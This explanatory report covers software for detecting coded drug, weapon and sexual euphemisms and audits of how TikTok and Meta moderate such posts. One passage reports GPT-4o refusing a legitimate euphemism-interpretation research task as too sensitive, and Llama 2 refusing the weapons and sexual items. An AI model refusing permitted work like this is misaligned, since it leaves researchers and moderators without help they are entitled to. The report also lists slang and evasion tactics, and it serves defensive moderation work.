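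Cantreader learns two vectors for each word, one from each collection, and measures how similar they are. For "popcorn", the similarity between Silk Road and Reddit was only 0.256. Some words vary a lot even in innocent writing, so Cantreader also compares Reddit with Wikipedia, where the similarity for "popcorn" was 0.474. It reports a word only if the first similarity is low and the second is high. A separate component then looks for a term that covers the hidden meaning, and it gave a 93 per cent probability that "popcorn" meant marijuana.

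Yuan and colleagues ran Cantreader on discussions from four underground forums, written between 2008 and 2016. It flagged 3,462 terms as coded words for drugs, hacking tools and other illicit goods, 2,491 of them previously unknown. They put its precision at 91 per cent, which would make about 310 of the flagged terms mistakes, and its recall at 77 per cent.

Cantreader depends on a comparison collection in which people use the words in their innocent sense. If people on Reddit also use "weed" mainly to mean marijuana, Cantreader will find little difference in the word's use between the two collections and may miss it.

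Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce Cantreader's results, even after contacting its makers several times. On their drug posts, none of its first ten suggestions and only ten of its first hundred were right. They found its output very sensitive to its settings. The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair to Cantreader, which looks for words with any kind of underground meaning. Zhu and colleagues counted only drug words as correct, although almost half of their posts came from a Bitcoin forum.

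### Guessing the missing word

Zhu and colleagues designed a detector that doesn't need a second collection of text. It takes a site's posts and a list of plain names, such as "heroin" and "marijuana". The researchers assumed that a euphemism fits into the same sentences as the plain name.

The software finds every sentence that contains a target keyword and hides the keyword. It passes the rest of the sentence to BERT, a masked language model, which is trained to predict a hidden word from the words around it. Zhu and colleagues had trained BERT further on the posts to teach it the forums' vocabulary.

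Many sentences are no help because almost anything could fill the gap. The software keeps a sentence only if at least one target keyword is among BERT's five most probable predictions for the gap. A sentence about a "former ___ addict" should pass this test, but "Why is it so hard to find ___?" should fail because BERT is likely to rank words such as "jobs" or "gold" higher.

The software then gives each word *c* in BERT's vocabulary a total,

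*w*(*c*) = Σ *h*(*c*, *m*),

where *h*(*c*, *m*) is the probability that BERT gives to *c* in the gap in sentence *m*, and the sum runs over the sentences that passed the test. The words with the highest totals go to the top of the list.

This example applies the calculation to two short sentences, with invented probabilities. Suppose BERT's top five guesses include "heroin" for the first and "marijuana" for the second, so both sentences pass.

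| Candidate | "He is a former ___ addict" | "We smoked ___ all night" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pot | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| coke | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| gold | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| jobs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ranking is sensible, with "pot" and "coke" at the top. Suppose the software had also kept "Why is it so hard to find ___?", where BERT gave "jobs" a probability of 0.20 and "coke" almost nothing. "Jobs" would then replace "coke" in second place. The filter had a large effect in the real test too. Without it, only three of the first ten drug suggestions were right instead of five.

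A high total means only that a word would fit where people on the forum write drug names. The software doesn't check whether anyone used the word as a code, so a person still has to read some posts that contain it.

### How many of the suggestions are right?

Zhu and colleagues measured precision, the share of suggestions that appeared on their reference lists of euphemisms. The table shows precision for the first 10, 20, 50 and 100 suggestions.

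| Topic | First 10 | First 20 | First 50 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Weapons | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Sexuality | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The sexual list is the most accurate at the start, but its accuracy also falls the fastest. Seven of the first ten suggestions were right, then one of the next ten, then 11 of the remaining 80. The target keywords include "breast", and a sentence that mentions one body part often makes sense with another, which is probably why "brain", "face" and "hair" are near the top. Similarly, the weapons list includes "gat" and "heater", both slang for a gun, but also "phone", "camera" and "flashlight", which people hold or point in much the same way as a gun.

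For drugs, the detector found 36 listed euphemisms in its first hundred suggestions, while the best earlier method found 19. For weapons, its advantage had almost disappeared by the hundredth suggestion. It had found 20, while a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector had found 18.

The drug scores are too low, because the answer list was incomplete. Fourteen of the first 30 drug suggestions were on the Drug Enforcement Administration's list, which leaves 16 apparent mistakes. Zhu and colleagues examined ten of these and concluded that five were correct. "Mushrooms", for example, means a hallucinogenic drug in many of the posts but was missing from the list. Counting all five raises the precision for the first 30 from 47 per cent to

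(14 + 5) / 30 ≈ 63 per cent.

That is a little generous, since one of the five, "cannabis", is a plain name. Most of the other mistakes they examined had some connection to drugs. For example, "oil" is part of "CBD oil", and "recovering" often comes before "addict".

Nobody knows the detector's recall, meaning the share of the euphemisms in the posts that it found, because measuring it requires a count of the euphemisms people actually used. The reference list can't provide that count, since some of its words never appear in the posts and others may appear only in their everyday sense. For example, the Drug Enforcement Administration lists "chicken" as a word for methamphetamine, but people on these forums may have used it only for the bird. Someone would have to read every sentence containing a listed word to find out, and would still miss codes that aren't on the list.

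### Working out the meaning

Identification doesn't need hand-labelled examples either, because the software can make training examples from sentences that name a drug plainly. It hides the name, such as "heroin", and uses it as the label for that sentence.

To interpret a euphemism such as "weed", the software collects all the sentences that contain it and hides the word. A first classifier throws out sentences that don't seem to be about drugs, such as those about gardening. A second classifier assigns each remaining sentence to one of 33 drug names, and the software counts each assignment as a vote. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, marijuana gets 36,100 votes and ecstasy gets 4,200, so marijuana would be the first guess.

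The first classifier was right for 90.1 per cent of test sentences, half of which were about drugs. It would be less effective for a word that people seldom use as a code. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sentences with "ice" are about methamphetamine, and that the classifier makes mistakes equally often in both directions. It keeps

0.901 × 50 ≈ 45

of the sentences about the drug and

0.099 × 950 ≈ 94

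of the innocent ones, so two-thirds of the votes come from sentences about frozen water. On a drug forum far more of the uses would be coded, and the votes would be more reliable.

The second classifier ignores word order and was right for only 24 per cent of its test sentences. Voting across sentences could in theory make up for that. If 24 of 100 votes were correct and the other 76 were spread evenly over the remaining 32 drugs, each wrong drug would get about 2.4 votes and the right one would win easily. The actual results for whole euphemisms were much worse.

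| Topic | Number of target keywords | First guess right | Right answer in first three | First guess by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 33 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Weapons | 9 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Sexuality | 12 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The errors must therefore have been concentrated on particular drugs. If the classifier regularly mistakes sentences about one drug for sentences about another, more sentences only add votes for the wrong answer.

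The chance figures assume that a guesser picks each name equally often, which makes the software look better than it should. Some keywords had only a few hundred training sentences and others had about 100,000. A program that always answered with a popular drug would probably score well above 0.03.

Part of the difficulty is that the classifier learns from sentences with plain names but has to interpret sentences with euphemisms, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncovering and Mitigating the Hidden Chasm*. People may write differently in the two cases. Somebody might use "heroin" when discussing treatment and "dope" when trying to buy some, and a classifier trained on the treatment sentences would have little evidence of what "dope" means. Hu and colleagues added a component that brings the two kinds of sentence closer together in the model's internal representation, which markedly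 improved several existing systems.

Zhu and colleagues slightly overstate the novelty of their identification method when they call it the first of its kind, as far as they know. Cantreader had already matched "popcorn" with marijuana, although it more often gave a broad category. *Towards Dark Jargon Interpretation in Underground Forums* (2020) had also described the problem as matching "dark" words with "clean" ones that have no hidden meaning.

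If the identification rate of 0.20 applied to the 36 correct words among the first hundred drug suggestions, the software would find and correctly interpret only about seven. A site that bans all drug sales may not care which drug a word means, so it could use the other 29 as well. On a site that permits advertisements for cannabis but not heroin, misidentifying the drug could lead a moderator to remove a permitted advertisement or allow a banned one.

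### Phrases and rare codes

The 2021 detector can suggest only single words that are already in BERT's vocabulary, so it can discover a new meaning for an old word but not a newly invented word or a phrase such as "black tar" for heroin. *Euphemistic Phrase Detection by Masked Language Model* (Zhu and Bhat, 2021) extended the method to phrases.

Their software first extracts common phrases from the posts with a tool called AutoPhrase. It keeps the 1,000 phrases whose vectors are closest to the average vector of the target keywords. It puts each of these into the gaps where drug names had been and adds up the probabilities as before. This step uses SpanBERT, a relative of BERT that can predict several missing words at once.

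Three of the first ten phrases and 11 of the first 50 were on the reference list. Using vector similarity alone, the software found only one in the first ten and three in the first 50. Some of the apparent mistakes were again real drug terms missing from the list, such as "nitrous oxide" (laughing gas), though that is a chemical name, not a code. Others were ordinary chemicals, including citric acid and isopropyl alcohol.

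Zhu and Bhat tested the method only on drugs, because most euphemisms in the weapons and sexual collections were single words. They expected it to work for other topics but had no evidence. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) later tested the same approach on emerging dogwhistles. A dogwhistle often has no plain name to use as a target keyword, so the researchers hid known dogwhistles and looked for phrases that could replace them.

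Codes that people improvise for a single conversation are much harder to find. Cantreader discards words when it has too little text to learn their meaning, and Zhu and Bhat ignored anything that appeared fewer than five times. Both rules are sensible because a vector learned from one or two sentences is mostly noise. But they limit the software to slang that is already established in a community, and it may find that slang only after many posts containing it have gone through.

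### Adding pictures and sound

A euphemism sometimes resembles the thing it stands for. Weeds and marijuana are both plants, and "coke" sounds like "cocaine". *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such resemblances in KOM-EI, an identification system that combines text with images and speech.

For each word, the researchers gathered pictures from Google and Wikipedia, generated a few more with an image model, and had six students choose the best four. They also generated one recording of the word's pronunciation. For sexual terms, they used only the recording, for legal reasons. None of this material came from people's posts, so KOM-EI doesn't show whether software can use the photograph in a post to interpret its coded caption, which would be more useful to a platform.

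KOM-EI hides the euphemism in the sentence, as Zhu's system does, and converts the sentence, the picture and the recording into vectors. It is trained to align these vectors, gives more weight to the parts of the picture and sound that fit the sentence, and chooses a target keyword. The table shows how often each system's first answer was right. Qwen-VL is an Alibaba model that processes text and images.

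| System | Drugs | Weapons | Sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| BERT, text only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| KOM-EI | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Pictures and sound appear to add 8 to 12 percentage points to the text-only scores, but some of the improvement may come simply from having the missing word. The text-only version receives a sentence with the coded word removed, while KOM-EI receives the same sentence and a recording of someone saying the word, such as "coke". A fairer test would have given the text-only version the word's spelling.

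Hu and colleagues conclude that KOM-EI beats large language models, but GPT-3.5 did slightly better on drugs. It did much worse on weapons, where its score of 0.17 was not much better than the 0.11 expected from guessing. Errors in the answer list may partly explain that low score. Hu and colleagues describe one weapons example in which the meaning listed as correct for "porn" was a long gun.

GPT-3.5 was very reliable with common slang and almost always recognised "weed". But in the sentence about vendors of "ice" and the purity of their product, it interpreted "ice" as frozen water. When the researchers told it that the word was a euphemism, it replied that it needed more context. KOM-EI was also cheaper. At the prices Hu and colleagues give, processing a million sentences would cost about $40 with KOM-EI and $350 with GPT-3.5.

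GPT-4o refused the task because the subject was sensitive, so the researchers left it out. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, answered questions about drugs but refused those about weapons and sex. A site that wants to use a general chatbot for this work would have to check that it will do the task.

### What do stronger models add?

GPT-3.5 and Qwen-VL are several generations old. Carpenter and colleagues ran the closest test of more recent models, but they asked the models only whether tweets were about opioids, so their results can't be compared directly with the 0.20 or 0.33 for drugs. Models that could usually tell when "smack" meant heroin would very probably do better than GPT-3.5 at naming the drug, but no published test has shown this yet on the same word lists.

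Stronger models have a clear advantage over fixed lists when the slang is new. In the test with invented slang, the Drug Enforcement Administration's list matched only 10 per cent of the opioid tweets, against an average of 59 per cent for the models. In an unfiltered sample of tweets, only about 5 per cent of those the list matched were about opioids.

Very common words remain difficult. Carpenter and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on "lean", which can mean a drink made with codeine cough syrup but usually has nothing to do with drugs. Of the 395 tweets GPT-4 flagged, one of the researchers judged 199 to be about opioids, 160 unclear and 36 unrelated.

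GPT-4 also seems to have missed many opioid tweets. The researcher checked a random sample of 1,284 tweets that it had marked as unrelated, and found seven that were about opioids. GPT-4 had given the same label to another 57,052 tweets that nobody checked. If these were like the sample, they contained about

7 / 1,284 × 57,052 ≈ 311

more opioid tweets. Adding the 236 that the researcher found gives a total of 547, of which GPT-4 flagged 199, or 36 per cent. An estimate based on seven tweets is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 55 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below the 82 per cent that GPT-4 achieved for "smack". Carpenter and colleagues ran only GPT-4 on "lean", because there were so many tweets, so newer models may do better.

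GPT-4's content filter did little harm in this case. It blocked 987 of the "lean" tweets, but the researcher judged only three of them to be about opioids. Most of the tweets it blocked across the study were violent, sexual or otherwise objectionable. The same filter could be a much bigger obstacle for a site looking for sexual euphemisms.

### Do these tools favour moderators?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that their algorithms "may help shift the balance in the direction of the moderators". This is plausible because the detector needs only the plain names of drugs, which change slowly. People can replace a euphemism as soon as a site bans it, but the site can run the detector again on each month's posts. Zhu and colleagues add that a writer trying to escape detection would have to change the whole sentence as well as the word, and that readers might then not understand the message.

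New words appear quickly. Yuan and colleagues estimated that about 28 new drug terms turned up each month on the forums they studied. At that rate, a list updated once a year would be about 336 terms behind by the time of each update. Yuan and colleagues also report complaints that the Drug Enforcement Administration's list was decades out of date.

The number of wrong suggestions would not be much of an obstacle. To find 28 new terms a month at a precision of 0.36, a moderator would have to check about

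28 / 0.36 ≈ 78

suggestions, which might take an afternoon. This assumes that the software leaves out words the site already knows and ranks new terms as accurately as established ones. It also assumes that all 28 terms appear among the suggestions, and with no measure of recall there is no evidence for that. New terms are rare at first, so the software probably misses many of them in the month when they appear.

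A strict ban list could also make the detector less useful. The software learns from sentences that contain the plain names. If a site deletes every post that mentions heroin, few sentences will remain in which to hide the word. The site could train the software on posts from elsewhere, but other communities may use different slang.

Zhu and colleagues could not test whether the software shifts the balance between evaders and moderators, because they had no posts from deliberate evaders and no trial with moderators. A trial would need to compare how many rule-breaking posts two groups of moderators find in the same number of hours, one with the software's suggestions and one without.

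## What happens to drug, weapon and sexual posts on real platforms?

Many posts that openly offer drugs or guns stay up on large platforms, so coded wording can explain only part of what moderation misses. In a University of Bath audit from October 2026, TikTok responded to 95.2 per cent of reports about drug-selling accounts with "no violation", even though the accounts used recognisable drug terms or images. Investigators have found equally open gun advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

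These outcomes are a different kind of evidence from toxicity scores. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, use their own moderation systems and disclose little about them. A post can stay up because the software didn't flag it, because a reviewer judged it acceptable, or because nobody acted on the flag. An outsider sees only that the post is still there. According to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*, the three companies even went to court to resist requests from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, for moderation data. They lost because they failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome.

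### Drug sellers on TikTok

The Bath audit covered 455 accounts that offered drugs to people in the United Kingdom between February and July 2026. Fourteen days after the reports, 83.5 per cent of the accounts were still public.

The remaining 16.5 per cent of accounts were no longer public after two weeks, but this is not a removal rate. If both percentages refer to all 455 accounts, TikTok found no violation in 433 cases and accepted at most 22 reports. Since 75 accounts were no longer public, at least 53 must have disappeared after TikTok had cleared them. TikTok may have caught some of these later by other means, and some owners probably deleted their accounts or made them private.

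Coded euphemisms can't be why TikTok cleared an account that showed or named the drug. The audit also can't show whether better-disguised sellers stay on the platform longer, because the researchers could report only accounts they recognised as selling drugs.

An earlier University of Bath study also found sellers who used plain names. *Up to 1 in 4 vapes confiscated in schools contains spice* reports that between June and August 2025, researchers identified 120 TikTok accounts and 83 Instagram accounts apparently selling "THC" e-liquids. THC is the main active ingredient of cannabis. The researchers were concerned that young people were getting spice, a group of more dangerous synthetic drugs, so the word "THC" may have misled buyers more than it misled moderators.

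The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es ran a similar test with a different drug, "tusi", or pink cocaine. *Le contamos a TikTok que más de 100 cuentas venden droga* (2026) describes more than 500 TikTok accounts that sold tusi or its ingredients, or showed how to make it. "Tusi" is open slang, since it has no common innocent meaning. One account, whose owner claimed to have been a wholesale supplier since 2020, had only 13 videos, but at least one had more than 2.5 million views.

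Maldita.es reported 111 profiles for breaking TikTok's own rules on drugs. It also reported 20 videos as illegal content, using the procedure that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. Those videos explicitly offered the drug or its ingredients for sale in EU countries.

| Test | What the researchers reported | Number | Share of reports TikTok rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Bath | Accounts offering drugs | 455 | 95.2% |
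| Maldita.es | Profiles, under TikTok's rules | 111 | 100% |
| Maldita.es | Videos, as illegal content | 20 | 25% |

TikTok upheld its decisions on the profiles when Maldita.es appealed. It removed 15 of the 20 videos, one of them only after an appeal, but left the accounts that posted them active. Similar videos on the same accounts also stayed up.

The difference between the last two rows is too large to be luck. If the reports are treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of videos removed is about 51 to 91 per cent. For profiles, the top of the interval is about 3 per cent. The drug was the same and the videos came from the reported accounts, so unfamiliar slang is an unlikely reason for the difference. TikTok may judge single videos more strictly than whole accounts, or it may take a legal complaint more seriously than a complaint that its own rules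 were broken. Maldita.es changed both the type of content reported and the type of complaint, so its test can't separate these explanations. It also notes that platforms seldom make clear how many times an account can break the rules before it faces consequences.

TikTok's other software seems to have handled the word "tusi" without difficulty. During the investigation, the search box suggested phrases about finding and making the drug, and the recommendation feed filled with more videos about it. TikTok also suggested profiles selling hashish, LSD and cocaine. This shows that TikTok had information connecting these accounts. It doesn't prove that TikTok had identified them as drug sellers, because a recommendation system can link videos that the same people watch without detecting that any are illegal.

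Removing every video that mentions a drug would be a poor solution. DW reports that a Drexel University team analysed hundreds of TikTok videos about substance use and found that more than half were about harm reduction, recovery or education.

### Gun advertisements on Meta's platforms

The best evidence on weapons comes from paid ads, which Meta reviews before they run. Meta describes the review as mainly automated and says it can cover an ad's text, images and video, as well as the page it links to. The Tech Transparency Project's *From Glocks to Ghost Guns* (2024) identified 237 ads for guns, gun accessories or ammunition that had passed this review despite breaking Meta's rules. Meta declined to comment.

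Many of the sellers were open about what they were selling. The text or images in 107 of the advertisements clearly offered Glock pistols, and nine advertisers had "Glock" in their page or account name. Another 34 advertisements offered illegal devices that turn a semiautomatic gun into an automatic one. Some sellers used coded language. One advertisement combined a common slang word for guns with three emoji of green water pistols, and another replaced a letter in two manufacturers' names with a symbol.

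These numbers don't measure what share of gun advertisements use codes. The researchers searched Meta's public library of advertisements for terms such as "pistol", "rifle" and "ammo", so they were bound to find mostly plain wording. They also searched for links to the messaging app Telegram, which could turn up coded advertisements too, and 157 of the 237 advertisements led to Telegram. The search would probably have missed advertisements that used only slang and had no Telegram link.

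Meta's ad library is incomplete because, outside the European Union, Meta deletes the record of an ad when it stops running, unless the ad concerns politics, elections or social issues. The Tech Transparency Project complained in 2022 that this made the full extent of gun advertising difficult or impossible to measure.

One case suggests that wording doesn't always determine whether a platform removes a post. Between May and August 2024, an advertiser ran three identical versions of a video offering the illegal conversion devices. Meta removed a version from May for breaking its rules, but a version from August ran without any intervention. Perhaps a user reported the May version, or Meta changed its software in the meantime.

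Platforms can also remove posts too late to matter much. An advertisement showing a handgun ran on Instagram from 31 May to 29 June 2024 and reached 67,000 users in Portugal and Spain before Meta's systems removed it. The account behind it stayed active and kept offering guns. The Tech Transparency Project cites a 2022 *Washington Post* report, which Meta did not dispute, that Facebook allowed gun sellers ten violations before banning them. Under such a policy, a seller can stay on the platform even if the software detects several of their advertisements.

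Meta did better in another part of the investigation. The researchers created Instagram accounts for fictional 16-year-olds interested in video games and recorded which accounts Instagram suggested to them over 40 days. None of the suggestions concerned guns. Keeping guns out of recommendations is easier than finding every gun advertisement, because Instagram can choose its suggestions from a limited set of accounts it considers safe. Still, the result suggests that a company can handle the same subject much better in one part of its service than in another.

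The investigation was a joint project with Everytown, an American group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. Everytown has also criticised YouTube in *Loaded Content* (2026), which argues that gun companies sponsor channels to sell firearms to millions of viewers, and that videos breaking YouTube's rules often stay up for months or years. Everytown has an interest in presenting enforcement as weak, but its complaint is about popular channels whose subject is obvious.

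### Sexual promotion

The clearest reports of coded words concern sexual content, but they contain hardly any numbers. The campaign groups Cease and Collective Shout studied how performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, promote themselves on TikTok. According to bdnews24's *TikTok accused of normalising sex industry via hidden OnlyFans promotion* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, the performers replace restricted words with euphemisms such as "corn" for porn, or with combinations of emoji. They also present their accounts as lifestyle content, with make-up tutorials and pet videos.

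TikTok replied that it prohibits sexual content and uses technology to enforce its rules. OnlyFans said its site is only for adults. The summary doesn't report how many accounts the groups examined or how many TikTok removed, so we can't tell whether the euphemisms worked. "Corn" has been a well-known substitute for years, and TikTok could easily have trained its software to recognise it. Performers may still use the word out of habit, or because viewers now recognise it as a sign of adult content.

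Much of the promotion doesn't depend on coded words. For *The OnlyFans funnel on social media* (2026), the British research company Revealing Reality followed up videos from the TikTok feeds of 14- and 15-year-olds. The videos imitated pornography without showing anything explicit, and many had openly suggestive hashtags. The performers' profiles led viewers through several intermediate pages to OnlyFans or similar sites. Revealing Reality thinks the extra steps were probably meant to make removal less likely.

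A text classifier has little evidence to use here, because the caption may contain no sexual offer and the offer itself is on another site. Software that analyses the video or follows the links has a better chance of detecting it. But the videos mostly appeared to comply with TikTok's written rules, so a platform that leaves one up may have detected its sexual nature and decided that its rules allow it.

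Platforms can make different decisions about the same video. Revealing Reality uploaded its examples to Vimeo to host them for its report, and Vimeo automatically removed one that was available on TikTok, saying it doesn't allow sexually explicit content or the promotion of sexual services. Vimeo may have more sensitive software than TikTok, stricter rules or both, but a single video isn't enough to tell.

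Age settings restricted some of what users could reach. Using a TikTok account registered to a 14-year-old, the researchers couldn't see external links on profiles, and Instagram blocked a similar account from some adult performers' pages. But the researchers could still find the videos on the TikTok account, and after they opened one, the app showed them a stream of similar ones.

Publicity may have had a small effect. After journalists from *The Times* asked the platforms for comment, a link disappeared from one of the YouTube accounts in the report. The researchers couldn't tell whether YouTube or the performer had removed it. When they repeated their search on 23 July 2026, they found other videos that led to adult sites by similar routes.

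Explicit material gets through too. A reader of the news site 404 Media saw a complaint on Reddit about an Instagram advertisement that showed a graphic close-up of a vulva. The reader looked up the advertiser in Meta's ad library, found that it was running around 800 advertisements on Meta's platforms, and told 404 Media. Meanwhile, Meta was removing 404 Media's stories about such advertisements for "nudity", and neither decision involved a euphemism.

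### Do people change their words after a ban?

The strongest evidence that people change their words comes from another topic, eating disorders. In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for several hashtags that promoted them, and put warnings on others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The title is an altered spelling of "thigh gap", one of the terms in question. Users responded to the restrictions by changing the spelling of the tags, and the new spellings became more complex over time.

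According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), participation and support were 15 to 30 per cent higher in communities that used the altered tags. Their posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger eating-disorder community. The full headline adds "It Makes It Worse", which is a stronger conclusion than the study can support.

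The higher figures could arise even if nobody became more active. Suppose that 1,000 people each write one post with the original tag. The posts of 800 casual users get ten likes and comments each, and those of 200 committed users get 20, so the average is

(800 × 10 + 200 × 20) / 1,000 = 12.

Instagram then restricts the tag, and 600 of the casual users give up instead of learning the new spelling. The average for the rest is

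(200 × 10 + 200 × 20) / 400 = 15,

which is 25 per cent higher. Yet the total number of likes and comments has halved, from 12,000 to 6,000. A study that compares averages can't distinguish this from a ban that made people more active. The real community may have shrunk less than this, or not at all, but the example shows why the average alone can't settle whether the ban did harm.

Later research offers some evidence that moderation helps. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. People on all three expressed similar worries and looked for similar support, but platforms with weaker moderation, such as Twitter/X, allowed toxic groups to form and amplify pro-anorexia messages. The platforms also differ in their users and design, so moderation may not explain the whole difference.

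An altered spelling is easier to ban than a euphemism, since a misspelt tag rarely has an innocent meaning. But *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (Gerrard, 2018) describes how some users gave up hashtags and other textual clues altogether. Neither a longer ban list nor a better text classifier would help with such posts, and a platform would have to rely on images, comments or connections between accounts.

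An interviewee in *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, a study of moderation and eating disorders, described a TikTok account devoted to videos of a very underweight woman's body. Commenters asked for diet tips and mentioned eating disorders, but the woman never did. Someone reported the account, and according to the interviewee, TikTok found no violation because the woman hadn't mentioned eating disorders. This is one person's description of TikTok's reasoning, though it fits a system that judges a post mainly by its own words.

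Drug and gun sellers may adapt less readily than these communities did, because they need words that strangers will search for. If a platform rarely removes accounts that use plain words, sellers also have little reason to switch to codes. Stricter enforcement could therefore increase the share of sellers who use codes, even if it reduced the number of sellers.

### Platforms' own removal figures

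Platforms publish much larger numbers than any outside investigator. According to Maldita.es, TikTok said in its latest Digital Services Act report that it closed 4.2 million accounts on its own initiative between January and June 2026. That number covers every kind of violation, and TikTok doesn't report how many it closed for offering "unsafe and prohibited products". If one in a thousand had been selling drugs, TikTok would have closed 4,200 drug accounts, over eight times as many as Maldita.es found.

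Such a number is compatible with the outside audits, because TikTok counts the accounts it removed, while an auditor can find only those still online. Suppose 10,000 accounts had offered drugs to British users and TikTok had removed 9,545 of them before the Bath researchers started looking. The researchers could still have found the other 455, reported them and received the same replies. They would also have got the same result if TikTok had removed none. The audit is good evidence about how TikTok responds to reports of surviving accounts, but not about how many drug accounts it removes overall.

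Platforms also like to publish a proactive rate, the share of removed posts that they found before anyone reported them. If the software finds *A* of the removed posts and user reports lead to the removal of another *R*, then

proactive rate = *A* / (*A* + *R*).

The proactive rate doesn't count posts that the platform never removes. Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break a rule. The software removes 190, user reports lead to the removal of another ten, and 800 stay up. The proactive rate is 190/200, or 95 per cent, although the platform has removed only 20 per cent of the posts.

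Coded language makes the rate especially misleading. If neither the software nor ordinary readers recognise a euphemism, the post adds nothing to *A* or *R*. Sellers could publish another 1,000 such posts and the proactive rate would stay at 95 per cent, while the share of rule-breaking posts removed would fall from 20 to 10 per cent. If the platform in this example had dismissed all user reports, its proactive rate would have risen to 100 per cent.

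To measure what it misses, a platform would have to have people who know the slang check a random sample of all its posts. The sample would need to be large, because if one post in 10,000 offered drugs, 100,000 posts would contain only about ten offers, too few to compare plain wording with coded wording. A platform could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from accounts its software has flagged as suspicious and then correcting for the oversampling. But it would still need some posts from accounts that look innocent, because successfully coded posts would be found there.

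## How should a platform moderate words with both an innocent and a coded meaning?

A platform should treat a word such as "pot" as a reason to check a post, not to remove it, because automatic removal would delete far more innocent posts than drug offers. A classifier trained on the site's own drug rule can pick out a much smaller set of posts for people to review. But reviewers also make mistakes, and in each of two well-documented cases, a harmless post about medicine failed two human reviews.

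### A ban list and a classifier on the same posts

Suppose 10,000 posts on a site contain "pot" and 300 of them offer marijuana. The other 9,700 are about cooking, gardening, drug laws or people's own experiences. A moderator needs 30 seconds to read a post. A classifier recognises 80 per cent of the offers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other posts. These numbers are invented.

| | Ban list | Classifier |
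|---|---|---|
| Offers flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Offers missed | 0 | 60 |
| Other posts flagged | 9,700 | 194 |
| Precision | 3% | 55% |
| Hours to review every flagged post | 83 | 3.6 |

A moderator reads 33 posts for every offer found with the ban list, and fewer than two with the classifier. If the site removes flagged posts without review, it deletes 9,700 innocent posts with the ban list and 194 with the classifier.

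The classifier's precision depends heavily on how common the offers are. If *p* is the share of posts that are offers, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If only 30 of the 10,000 posts were offers, the same classifier would find 24 of them and wrongly flag about 199 other posts, so its precision would be 11 per cent. On a test set where half the posts were offers, its precision would be 98 per cent. A site choosing a classifier should therefore ask for the recall and the false-alarm rate, and estimate *p* from a sample of its own posts.

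The rates invented for the "pot" example are better than some real ones. With Llama Guard 4's recall of 69 per cent and false-alarm rate of 11 per cent, precision would be 16 per cent, and the review would take almost 11 hours.

### Why not lower the toxicity threshold?

A site that already uses a toxicity classifier could lower its threshold until coded offers start to appear in the review queue. The next table, also invented, covers all 100,000 posts on the same site, including the 300 offers and 10,000 rude posts.

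| Threshold | Offers flagged | Rude posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6,000 | 900 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 9,500 | 6,000 | 130 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 4,806 posts to the queue, of which 4,000 are rude and six are offers. At a threshold of 0.2, the moderators find 100 offers, but only 0.6 per cent of the posts they read are offers, compared with 0.3 per cent if they read posts at random.

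Real offers might be even harder to find this way, since coded drug sentences averaged only 0.178 in the test by Zhu and colleagues.

### Separate classifiers, context and word lists

A separate classifier for drug sales avoids this problem because its training labels concern offers, not rudeness. The cost is that the site needs labelled examples, a threshold and regular checks for every rule it enforces this way. False alarms also add up. Suppose a site runs ten classifiers, each of which wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless posts. If their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless posts that at least one of them flags is

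1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18 per cent.

Some rules also depend on why a person takes a drug. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes one in its decision *Asking for Adderall®*. Adderall is a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Meta treats it as a "pharmaceutical drug" when people take it as intended, but as a "non-medical drug" when a post is about getting high. Meta applies stricter rules to non-medical drugs, so a classifier that only detects the drug's name can't determine which rules apply.

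Other details in a post can help separate an offer from a recipe. Suppose that 60 per cent of the marijuana offers mention a price, compared with 1 per cent of the other "pot" posts. Flagging only posts with a price would catch 180 offers and 97 other posts, a precision of 65 per cent. If the site flagged only those that also included a phone number or a link to a messaging app, found in half of the offers and 2 per cent of the other posts, it would catch 90 offers and about two other posts. Precision would rise to 98 per cent, but the site would miss 210 of the 300 offers.

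That calculation assumes prices and contact details occur independently, which is too optimistic because someone selling a cooking pot will probably give both. A £40 price doesn't settle what "heater" means in a listing either, since household heaters have prices too.

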